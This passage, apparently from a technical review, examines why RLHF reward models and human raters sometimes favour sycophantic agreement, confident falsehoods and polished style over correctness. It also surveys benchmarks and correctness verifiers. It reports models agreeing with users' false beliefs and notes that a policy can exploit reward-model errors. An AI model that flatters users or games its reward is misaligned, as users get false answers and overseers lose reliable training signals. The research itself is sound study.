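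*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives two reasons a rater can choose an answer that agrees with a false belief. The answer may seem kinder to the user, or the rater may hold the same false belief. Only the first reason counts against the premise that raters want the truth, because a rater who shares the mistake may want the truth but fail to recognize it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that shared mistakes are more common when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

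Agreement is also often the right response, as when a user says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid in three datasets of human choices between answers. The model also placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

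| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

In the remaining pairs, the largest group in every dataset, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, it was 14.5 points in Anthropic's data, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but only 3.4 in Anthropic's data, and Community Alignment annotators slightly favored the less agreeable answer. Higher stakes had no consistent effect. From low-stakes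 to high-stakes claims, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's data.

These results weaken the common explanation that human feedback makes language models sycophantic because raters simply like agreement. Sharma and colleagues found a preference in Anthropic's data for answers that match the user's beliefs. Some of that preference may come from cases where the user was right, although the analysis tried to control for truthfulness. The pressure towards inappropriate agreement is real but concentrated in certain datasets and kinds of claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because each project asked for judgments in a different way. The prompts and answers also differ, so comparing the datasets can't isolate that cause.

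Personal advice is harder to assess because it often has no correct answer. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that preference datasets also reward answers that protect a user's self-image, for example by accepting a questionable assumption in the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences in later work by Cheng's group as small.

### Raters can tell which answer is correct

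*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how well crowdworkers find errors. The crowdworkers checked news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions for ten types of error, including repetition, irrelevance, factual error and refusal of a reasonable request. They agreed with one another most about refusals, at 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and least about factual errors, at 0.64. Finding a factual error usually means looking something up, whereas a refusal is visible in the text.

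Crowdworkers' general impression of an answer also affected their judgment of its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer written for a different prompt. The mismatch makes the answer irrelevant but its statements no less true, and crowdworkers had instructions to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. They still marked these answers as factually wrong more often.

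In a second experiment, the researchers told language models to write cautiously or assertively, and hid this instruction from the crowdworkers. They also checked a sample of answers carefully themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found a factual error.

| Instruction on tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
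| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. Part of the real difference in errors between assertive and cautious answers may come from length, since the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' exact percentages are uncertain because they checked only about 50 to 60 answers for each instruction and knew what they were testing for. But the two groups' results move in opposite directions, which is hard to explain if crowdworkers can reliably recognize a confident falsehood.

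Sharma and colleagues studied a more direct choice between truth and error. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. Five crowdworkers without internet access then judged each pair of answers, one that corrected the user with an explanation and one that convincingly agreed. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions, which were those that the language model Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because a reward model had picked each from 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so a wish to have their own views confirmed can't easily explain their mistakes.

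Citation errors also divide into those raters can see and those they have to look up. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges penalized answers whose citations didn't match their own reference lists, which a careful reader can notice from the answer alone. Checking whether a source supports a claim takes more work. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of people's votes between AI systems that search the web, found that irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as citations that supported a claim, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. However, *SciArena* (2025) found that users of a platform for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. So some groups of raters either check citations or know the literature well enough to notice bad ones.

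### Correctness outweighs other merits

Hosking and colleagues had a separate group of crowdworkers rate the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they considered important. They then estimated how much each error type lowered the rating, using a regression that sets a type's weight to zero if it adds little to the prediction. Six of the ten types had a nonzero weight. Refusal had by far the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much smaller ones. The other four types each occurred in less than 1 percent of answers, so the result doesn't show that people don't mind harmful content or bad grammar.

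The low weight for factual errors could mean that raters care little about them or that they don't notice them. The experiment can't fully separate the two, because crowdworkers supplied the error labels and, as the second experiment showed, they miss many errors. Either way, a refusal lowers the reward model's score for an answer much more than a false statement does.

Assertive answers also got better ratings, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and rated quality. The correlation between complexity of language and rated quality was 0.53. Good answers may also sound more confident, so these figures don't show that an assertive tone caused the higher ratings. But the answers that language models wrote under the cautious instruction got the lowest ratings, although they contained the fewest factual errors by the researchers' count. Refusals rose from 3.5 to 24 percent of answers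 under that instruction, which probably explains part of the low ratings.

Other merits can easily outweigh truth, as the analysis by Sharma and colleagues illustrates. Their 23 features together predicted 71.3 percent of raters' choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model did. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Suppose truthfulness had this maximum effect. A more truthful answer would then win 56 percent of the time against an otherwise equal answer, an advantage of 0.24 in log odds. If the other answer were ahead on two features with the same effect, such as agreement with the user and a better tone, the more truthful answer would be 0.24 behind overall and win only 44 percent of the time.

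The real effect of truthfulness may be larger, because GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, and its mistakes would make truthfulness look less important. Raters presumably also react more strongly to a blatant falsehood than to a subtle one, and an average hides that difference. Length can have a much larger effect than 6 points. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* estimates the effect of a difference in length on an answer's win rate at 21.4 percent.

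### The reward model learns correctness itself

A reward model can learn to favor wrong answers even when raters choose answers only for being correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that this could happen when most users in a dataset make valid claims. Raters who care only about truth will then mostly choose answers that agree with the user, and a reward model trained on those choices could learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims.

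Bharadwaj and colleagues used the rewritten answers described in the previous section to compare what people and reward models favor. On average, people slightly disliked the added features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a reward model favored them (+0.36). Because people judged the same pairs, this is strong evidence that reward models use substitutes for quality. Flattery was an exception to this pattern, but general-purpose language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer in 75 to 85 percent of cases, compared with about half for people. A team that uses these models in place of human raters may therefore introduce a bias that people don't have.

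Sharma and colleagues also used the reward model from Claude 2's training to score answers to the 266 misconceptions. It gave a convincing answer that agreed with the misconception a higher score than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. The bare correction was at a disadvantage because it only told users they were wrong, without details, much like answer A next to answer B. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher up to 45 percent of the time.

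The researchers added a short exchange to the start of the reward model's input, before the conversation being scored. In this exchange, the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. With this addition, the same network selected truthful answers more often. Its ordinary score therefore leaves out some of the information about truth that the network can use.

A language model, instructed to be sycophantic, wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception. The Claude 2 reward model and an ideal selector, which always picks a truthful answer if there is one, then each chose from these answers. For the hardest misconceptions, the ideal selector picked a sycophantic answer about 25 percent of the time and the reward model about 75 percent. So in about half of these cases, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available. Across all the misconceptions, answers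 chosen by the reward model's score were still more truthful than answers chosen at random.

Shapira and colleagues found similar errors in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a user's unjustified challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score.

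Such a result doesn't require any fault in the reward model. Shapira and colleagues prove that if raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the log odds of raters choosing them over correcting answers are positive on average. A simple majority of choices doesn't determine the result, because a strong preference in a few pairs can outweigh a mild preference in the rest. Suppose raters choose agreement 55 percent of the time in nine out of ten pairs, and the correction 95 percent of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. The average log odds are then 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94, or about −0.11, so corrections score higher on average.

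### A polished falsehood against "I don't know"

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers tested reward models on pairs of answers written to check for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In one pair, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The first answer is an apology for not knowing, with a suggestion to search Google. The second is presented as the result of a search of a government website, and explains the Electoral College in two fluent paragraphs. The reward model strongly preferred the second answer, even though it gives the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538, and the number needed to win as 250 instead of 270. It also leaves out the two electors that each state gets for its senators.

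It was the worst of three confident errors on the test. In all three, the reward model scored a sophisticated but misleading explanation above an honest admission of ignorance. The researchers had written the election answers by hand, while the reward model had been trained only on answers from language models. They suggest that this difference may explain why the model got the example so badly wrong, which would be a failure of the fourth premise. But crowdworkers might have chosen the same answer. The researchers didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and noticed that they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. No crowdworkers judged this pair, so we can't tell from it which premise failed.

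It is not clear that the reward model misjudged quality. The rejected answer makes no false claim about elections, but it also doesn't explain how they work. The preferred answer conveys the general idea that voters in each state choose electors and that in most states the winner gets all of them. A reader who remembers only that has learned something true, so the preferred answer could reasonably win if judged only on helpfulness.

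However, the user can't tell which parts to trust, and the supposed government source makes checking seem unnecessary. A student who copied the numbers into an essay would have been better off searching for them. The preferred answer was less truthful, and it was also worse by the researchers' standard, which included honesty.

### Better labels and what they repair

Developers can reply that these problems come from cheap labels and that better ones would solve them. Using expert raters is an obvious way to address the second premise. The preference dataset MultiPref has separate labels from crowdworkers and screened experts. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), the two groups often disagree about individual pairs, although both sets of labels rank language models in the same order. Reward models learn from the individual pairs, so the choice of raters matters for training even though the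 rankings are the same. Three language models acting as judges agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, so AI raters may be a poor substitute for experts.

Expertise alone may not be enough to judge difficult claims correctly. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists judged 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly. Four-fifths of those claims contained planted errors, so the specialists must have misjudged at least about a quarter of the false claims. Their accuracy rose to 90.9 percent over four rounds in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI systems instead of starting from scratch. Research reports are harder to check than most chatbot answers, but the result suggests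 that good evidence helps even experts.

Search tools also address the second premise, provided that raters have time to use them. Hosking and colleagues told their error-checkers to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but the checkers still missed most of the errors. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers. At about £13 an hour, the study's median pay, that allows less than three minutes to read both answers and check them for every type of error. *Cheems* (2025), a project that builds Chinese reward models, employs professional annotators, assigns them prompts by expertise and lets them use any resources for fact-checking. Each annotator compares about 40 sets of three answers in an eight-hour day, or one set every 12 minutes. The guidelines for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also allow annotators to search the web and get help from language models.

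Better instructions mainly help the first and third premises hold, by telling raters to value correctness and how much weight to give it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends rating different qualities separately, or telling raters explicitly to put accuracy before fluency. It also recommends letting raters say when they cannot judge, which keeps some guesses out of the data. Some evidence suggests that drawing raters' attention to errors works. When Hosking and colleagues had the same people check for errors and then rate overall quality, the ratings tracked almost every type of error more closely than ratings from people who only rated quality. But instructions don't make the second premise hold, because raters can only penalize the errors they find.

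*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) combines several of these remedies in a check of model answers. Annotators with science or engineering degrees see the reference answer next to the two candidates. They must judge correctness first, and may consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the candidates are otherwise tied. They can also mark both candidates as bad.

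None of these measures guarantees the fourth premise. Even with perfect labels, a reward model could still learn to favor length if correct answers in the data were usually longer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how preferences vary with the validity of users' claims, then reweighting the data before training so that agreement isn't rewarded when the user needs correcting. They haven't yet trained a model on such reweighted data. Bharadwaj and colleagues also target the fourth premise by adding pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always loses, with the mixed results described earlier.

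Giving raters a reference answer is the most thorough fix, but it works only for prompts that have one. For those prompts, developers can also train a model to judge correctness directly instead of using preferences.

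## How often reward models rank correct answers above wrong ones

Researchers test whether scores track correctness by using prompts with known correct answers. A reward model scores one correct answer and at least one wrong answer to each prompt, and the researchers count how often the correct answer scores highest. Prompt offsets don't affect the result, because the answers being compared share a prompt. Ai2's *RewardBench*, the first benchmark for reward models used in RLHF, uses two answers per prompt and counts a win when the better one scores higher.

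Random scoring would pick the correct answer 50 percent of the time from two answers, and 25 percent of the time from four answers with one correct. The same reward model can therefore get quite different results on the same material, depending on how many answers are compared at once. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall score of 71.8 for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 on RewardBench 2 in the usual four-answer format. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.7 for the same model when comparing the answers two at a time.

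### One correct answer among four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six categories. About 70 percent are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots, so reward models are unlikely to have been trained on them. The factuality and mathematics categories test correctness most directly.

To test reward models on factuality, Malik and colleagues collected ordinary answers from nine language models and also told the models to write answers with subtle errors. One wrong answer about cricket describes a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. GPT-4o labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30 percent of sets on which the two models disagreed. They checked only some of the rest by hand, so the labels could still contain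 mistakes that both models made.

For mathematics, language models wrote several answers to each problem, and the most common result became the reference answer. Another model then graded the answers against it. Neither step is fully reliable, so the researchers checked all 183 problems by hand. One problem is to classify a triangle with angles of 27, 73 and 80 degrees. The triangle is described as acute and scalene in the correct answer and as obtuse in the three wrong ones.

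The table shows some of the leading results at publication, in percent. The first three models are reward models, and the last two are language models used as judges.

| Model | Factuality | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 77.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 79.9 | 77.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 74.1 | 69.9 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 87.2 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 89.8 |

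The Llama-based Skywork model had the best average over all six categories, 84.1. It gave the correct answer the highest score in 142 of the 183 mathematics problems. In each of the other 41, between one and three wrong answers scored at least as high as the correct one, so the model correctly ordered between 78 and 93 percent of the pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. With so few problems, the margin of error is about 6 points, and the difference between the two Skywork models in mathematics is too small to show which is better.

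The factuality result may overstate how well reward models do in normal use, where language models make only ordinary mistakes. Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble when all the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes than when some contained errors a model had been asked to make.

Training data also has a large effect. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two sets of preference pairs, Tulu and Skywork, using five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With every base model, the best reward model trained on Tulu scored 8.5 to 12.9 points higher in factuality than the best one trained on Skywork. GPT-4o had chosen the preferred answers in the Tulu pairs and helped label the benchmark's factuality answers, so part of this advantage may be agreement with GPT-4o's judgement. In mathematics, the base model mattered more. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter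 Qwen 2.5 reached 71.6 percent, slightly higher than the 69.9 percent reached by one built on a Llama model ten times as large.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which has results for 188 models, lists the benchmark as not saturated, meaning that models still have room to improve. In a September 2026 comparison of 21 models in *Diffusion Reward Models*, the Qwen-based Skywork model had the highest overall score, 78.2. Many of the figures in that comparison come from a 2025 paper.

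### When several answers are correct

Another category of RewardBench 2, called Ties, has 102 prompts with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". One of the two parts of the category's score requires the reward model to rate every correct answer above every wrong one. This is much harder to do by chance than ordering a pair. If a prompt had seven correct answers and three wrong ones, random scores would succeed once in 120 attempts.

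The second part requires the gap between correct and wrong answers to be larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives the rainbow colors "red" 3.0, "green" 2.4 and "violet" 1.8, and gives the wrong answer "brown" 1.5. Every correct answer scores above the wrong one, so the model passes the first part. It fails the second because only 0.3 separates "violet" from "brown", while 1.2 separates "red" from "violet".

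A language model trained on these scores would gain four times as much by switching from "violet" to "red" as by switching from "brown" to "violet". Malik and colleagues included the second part so that the reward for being correct would be larger than the reward for always giving the same correct answer.

The Llama-based Skywork model scored 81.2 on Ties, below several larger models with lower average scores. Model size seems to help on Ties. When Malik and colleagues used the same combined data to train reward models from an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu, the smaller model scored 60.6 on Ties and the larger scored 83.1.

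### Style against substance

RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether a reward model scores the better answer higher even when the worse one looks more impressive. It covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. The right answer in the safety part is sometimes a refusal, so some labels are not about factual correctness.

Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, and a language model rewrites both so that each exists in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons, which fall into three groups of three:

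- **Easy:** the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Hard:** the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate on the easy, normal and hard comparisons. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on a standard set of preference pairs. Over five training runs, its accuracy averaged 87.6 percent on the easy comparisons, 70.6 percent on the normal ones and 42.4 percent on the hard ones, where random guessing would average 50 percent.

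Converting these percentages to odds shows that style affected the outcome more than correctness did. With equal styles, the correct answer won 2.4 times for every loss. A style advantage for the correct answer roughly tripled those odds, to 7.1, and a disadvantage cut them to about a third, or 0.74.

The model's overall accuracy of 66.9 percent doesn't show this. Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimated how each training pair affected the model's performance on the three groups, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. Accuracy rose to 56.6 percent on the hard comparisons and fell to 73.6 percent on the easy ones. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, at 66.4 percent, as did accuracy on comparisons with equal styles, at 69.1 percent. The new weights seem to have reduced the influence of style without making the model any better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

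Some recent language models do much better as judges. *Beyond Length Scaling* reports overall RM-Bench accuracies of 93.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 91.4 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Smaller differences between published figures are less reliable, because *Beyond Length Scaling* reports 72.4 percent for the older Skywork model and *Diffusion Reward Models* reports 64.7 percent for the same model.

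### Harder questions

Two other benchmarks from 2024 use questions from demanding subjects. The correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) combines questions from five existing tests of science, general knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following with right and wrong answers written by language models. Malik and colleagues warn that a model may have already seen these questions, a problem called contamination, because the tests were published before. JudgeBench pairs right and wrong answers to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

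The figures below, from *Diffusion Reward Models*, are percentages, and chance is 50 on both benchmarks.

| Model | PPE correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 75.1 | 73.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a judge | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o, as a judge | 67.1 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61.4 | 53.2 |

Of the twelve conventional reward models in the comparison, all but the new Skywork model scored between 56 and 64 percent on PPE correctness and between 53 and 66 percent on JudgeBench. A model with 60 percent accuracy ranks the wrong answer higher in two pairs out of five. The older Skywork model, trained on about 80,000 pairs, scored 60.7 percent on PPE correctness. The new model was trained on 26 million curated pairs, so more and better preference data may explain much of the improvement, although their base models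 also differ.

Judges that write out their reasoning can solve the problem before they compare the answers. To test whether this helps, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one version of an 8-billion-parameter judge to work through the task first and another to consider a broad list of criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. On comparisons with a correct answer, pooled from five benchmarks, an ordinary judge trained on the same amount of data was right 76.4 percent of the time. The version that worked through the task first did slightly better, at 77.7 percent, and the version that used the list did clearly worse, at 71.5 percent.

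### Evidence that scores respond to correctness

These results don't show whether preference training teaches a network anything about correctness, or whether correct answers just tend to have other features that raters like. One control experiment shows at least that the preference labels carry information about correctness. Malik and colleagues trained some reward models with these labels flipped, and one of them scored 40.0 percent on PPE correctness. Two models trained with the same settings on the original labels scored 58.8 and 60.8 percent. Flipping the labels turned a modest tendency to favor correct answers into an equally modest tendency to favor wrong ones.

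Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven tests, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Reward models with higher RewardBench 2 scores generally picked better answers, with a correlation of 0.87. Of the benchmark's six categories, factuality correlated most strongly with these results.

Tracking the score as an answer unfolds gives more direct evidence, but an ordinary reward model can't provide it, because training uses only the model's output at the last token and its earlier outputs are mostly noise. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) compared the outputs halfway through two answers and found that ordinary reward models favored the better answer only 48 to 60 percent of the time.

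Nikulkov added two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. One penalizes the squared difference between the output at each token and the final score, and the other penalizes jumps between neighboring tokens. With these terms, the output at each token approximates the average final score of answers that begin the same way. Accuracy halfway through an answer rose as high as 88.9 percent for the largest model, and accuracy at the end stayed about the same.

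When this largest model read "It is Rome" as an answer to a question about Italy's capital, the score fell during the first two words and rose sharply at "Rome". Adding "GA", which makes the answer a city in the US state of Georgia, lowered the score. So did calling Rome "The City of Love". In another test, the prompt asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and the answer had 10 where 8 belonged. The score dropped sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovered as the model read the later numbers, which were correct.

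A preference for confident or long answers could hardly produce these changes, since 8 and 10 don't differ in tone or length. The network must have some information about which number is right. But the score also depends on things other than correctness, since "Rome" scored higher than "It is Rome" in the same examples, although both are correct.

The examples are also easy, and a systematic test gave weaker results. ProcessBench measures how well a model finds the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, on a scale from 0 to 100. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with Nikulkov's method on ordinary preference pairs averaged 23.7. The same method reached 44.9 with mathematical data labelled by whether the final answer was correct, and a much larger model trained on labels for each step reached 78.3. The network learned something about correctness from preference pairs, but far less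 than it could have learned from labels that record correctness.

### Scores of right and wrong solutions overlap

Even when a reward model ranks two answers correctly, one answer's score alone may not show whether that answer is right. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (May 2026) gives an example using GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with known numerical answers. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a reward model scored them. The scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped substantially, and a fair number of correct solutions scored lower than incorrect solutions to the same problem.

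The researchers needed a test set on which the reward model scored correct solutions above incorrect ones. For each problem, they paired a random correct solution with the highest-scored incorrect one, and kept the pair only if the correct solution scored at least 2 points higher. This filter guaranteed 100 percent ranking accuracy on the remaining pairs. The correct solutions averaged about 25 and the incorrect ones about 15, but the two sets of scores overlapped heavily.

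The correct solution scored higher in every pair, so this remaining overlap must come from differences between problems. Because of the overlap, no single score threshold could separate the correct solutions from the incorrect ones.

### From ranking accuracy to the probability of being correct

Suppose a reward model picks the correct answer in 90 percent of benchmark pairs. That figure applies only when exactly one of the two answers is correct, which benchmark designers ensure. In the GSM8K test, for instance, the researchers discarded problems for which the language model had written only correct or only incorrect solutions. Someone scoring new answers doesn't know whether any of them is correct, so the higher-scored of two answers doesn't necessarily have a 90 percent chance of being correct.

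The table shows what happens when a language model writes two independent answers to a prompt and, if exactly one is correct, the reward model ranks it higher 90 percent of the time.

| Share of the language model's answers that are correct | Both correct | Exactly one correct | Both wrong | Higher-scored answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 97% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 70% |
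| 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% | 17% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The last column is the share of cases where both answers are correct plus 90 percent of the share where exactly one is. In the first row, this is 81 + 0.9 × 18, or about 97 percent. The reward model is equally accurate in the first three rows, but the chance that its choice is correct drops from 97 to 17 percent because the prompts get harder. You can't tell from the score gap which row applies, since two wrong answers can be as far apart in score as a right and a wrong one.

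Sampling more answers helps only if at least one of them is correct. If 1 percent of a language model's answers to a prompt are correct, 16 independent samples will all be wrong 85 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 16). In those cases, best-of-16 returns a wrong answer however good the reward model is. The same would happen with the Everest question if the language model never produced answer A.

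A single score is even less informative than a gap, because it also includes the prompt offset. As with thresholds, a developer would need checked answers to similar prompts, all from the same language model, to convert scores into probabilities of being correct.

A reward model that predicts a range of scores can be used to flag some unreliable choices. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* samples 32 scores for each answer. Wang, He and colleagues used it to choose among several answers to each question in the five PPE correctness tests, then set aside the 30 percent of questions where the runner-up's sampled scores most often beat the winner's. Accuracy on the remaining questions was 2.8 percentage points higher on average. The largest gain was in mathematics, where accuracy rose from 50.8 to 57.0 percent.

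## Scores trained on correctness instead of preference

When answers can be checked, developers can train a network on whether each answer is correct instead of on which answer raters preferred. This network is called an outcome verifier. Like a reward model, it takes a prompt and one answer as input, but it estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced outcome verifiers and the GSM8K mathematics problems. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers labeled each solution by whether its final number was right. They trained a verifier on these labels, and for each test problem it picked the solution it scored highest out of 100 new ones. A 6-billion-parameter language model with a verifier did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter one without.

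### The two losses

Call the verifier's raw output for one answer v, so that its estimated probability is sigmoid(v).

- **Reward model, for a preference pair:** −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))
- **Outcome verifier, for a correct answer:** −log sigmoid(v)
- **Outcome verifier, for a wrong answer:** −log(1 − sigmoid(v))

Each term in the verifier's loss uses only one answer, so an offset shared by all answers to a prompt no longer cancels. Suppose a verifier returns 2, −2 and −4 for Everest answers A, B and C, which correspond to probabilities of 88, 12 and 2 percent. If only A is labeled correct, the average loss is 0.09. Subtracting 10 from all three outputs would cut A's probability to 0.03 percent and raise the average loss to 2.67. The same subtraction would not change a reward model's loss.

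The loss also explains why the output can be read as a probability. Suppose the network can't distinguish between 100 answers, 70 of which are correct, and gives each the same probability q. The average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which has its minimum of 0.61 at q = 0.7 and rises to 0.76 at q = 0.9. Cobbe and colleagues used the squared error instead, which is also lowest when q equals the share of correct answers, and found that the choice of loss made a negligible difference.

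Outputs for different prompts therefore share a scale. If a calibrated verifier gives 0.88 to an answer about Everest and 0.30 to an answer about a medieval treaty, the first is more likely to be correct, even though nobody compared the two. Regression on helpfulness ratings also fixes the offset, but a rating of 3, unlike a probability, has no meaning outside the rating scale. With a calibrated verifier, a developer could use one threshold for all prompts, or withhold an answer when every candidate is probably wrong. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the error rate of its best system on GSM8K fell from 12.7 to 2.7 percent when the system could abstain on 30 percent of the questions.

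### The Everest answers under four rewards

A program can check correctness without a trained network by comparing the final answer with a known one or running tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, points out that a program returns the same score every time and uses very little compute, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that the policy can find and exploit.

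Another type of reward gives partial credit for declining to answer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called KnowRL, whose correctness reward is 2 for a right answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. The table applies these rewards to the Everest answers.

| Answer | Preference score | Verifier's probability | Program check | KnowRL's correctness reward |
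|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "About 70 °C." | 1.2 | 88% | 1 | 2 |
| B, the fluent wrong paragraph | 2.0 | 12% | 0 | −1 |
| C, "I don't know." | −1.5 | 2% | 0 | 1 |

Only the preference score puts B first. The verifier still scores B above C, although both are labeled "wrong". C gives no temperature, so it cannot be correct, while the verifier assigns B a small probability of being correct. Training on correctness alone therefore doesn't make a confident falsehood score below an honest admission of ignorance.

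KnowRL's reward does rank C above B. If a language model guesses correctly with probability p, a guess earns an average of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, points, which is more than the 1 point for declining only when p is above two-thirds. Under the program check, by contrast, a guess never earns less than declining.

The program check also depends on its reference answer. The two sources for the boiling point gave about 70 °C and 72 °C, so a program that accepted only 72 would mark A as wrong.

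### Checking each step

A solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and a check of only the final answer will still mark it correct. Step-by-step verifiers, also called process reward models, instead estimate whether each step is right.

Uesato and colleagues compared an outcome verifier with a step verifier on GSM8K. For the step verifier, people marked the first major mistake in each solution. When each verifier chose among solutions from the same language model, the final-answer error rates were similar, at 14.8 percent for the outcome verifier and 14.1 percent for the step verifier.

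The quality of the reasoning depended more on how the language model was trained. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only right final answers, 12.4 percent of the solutions with a right answer contained a wrong step. Using an outcome verifier's score as the reward cut this to 5.5 percent. Both percentages are rough, because raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The verifier's predictions for individual steps agreed better with people's step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on, so it had learned something about good reasoning.

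On harder problems, step labels also improved the final answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to competition problems. Their verifier scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. At 98 percent per step, five steps score 0.90 and twenty score 0.67. Longer solutions therefore tend to score lower, unlike with many reward models. Choosing solutions by this score solved 78.2 percent of the test problems, clearly more than choosing by an outcome verifier. The two verifiers had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where both were trained on the same solutions.

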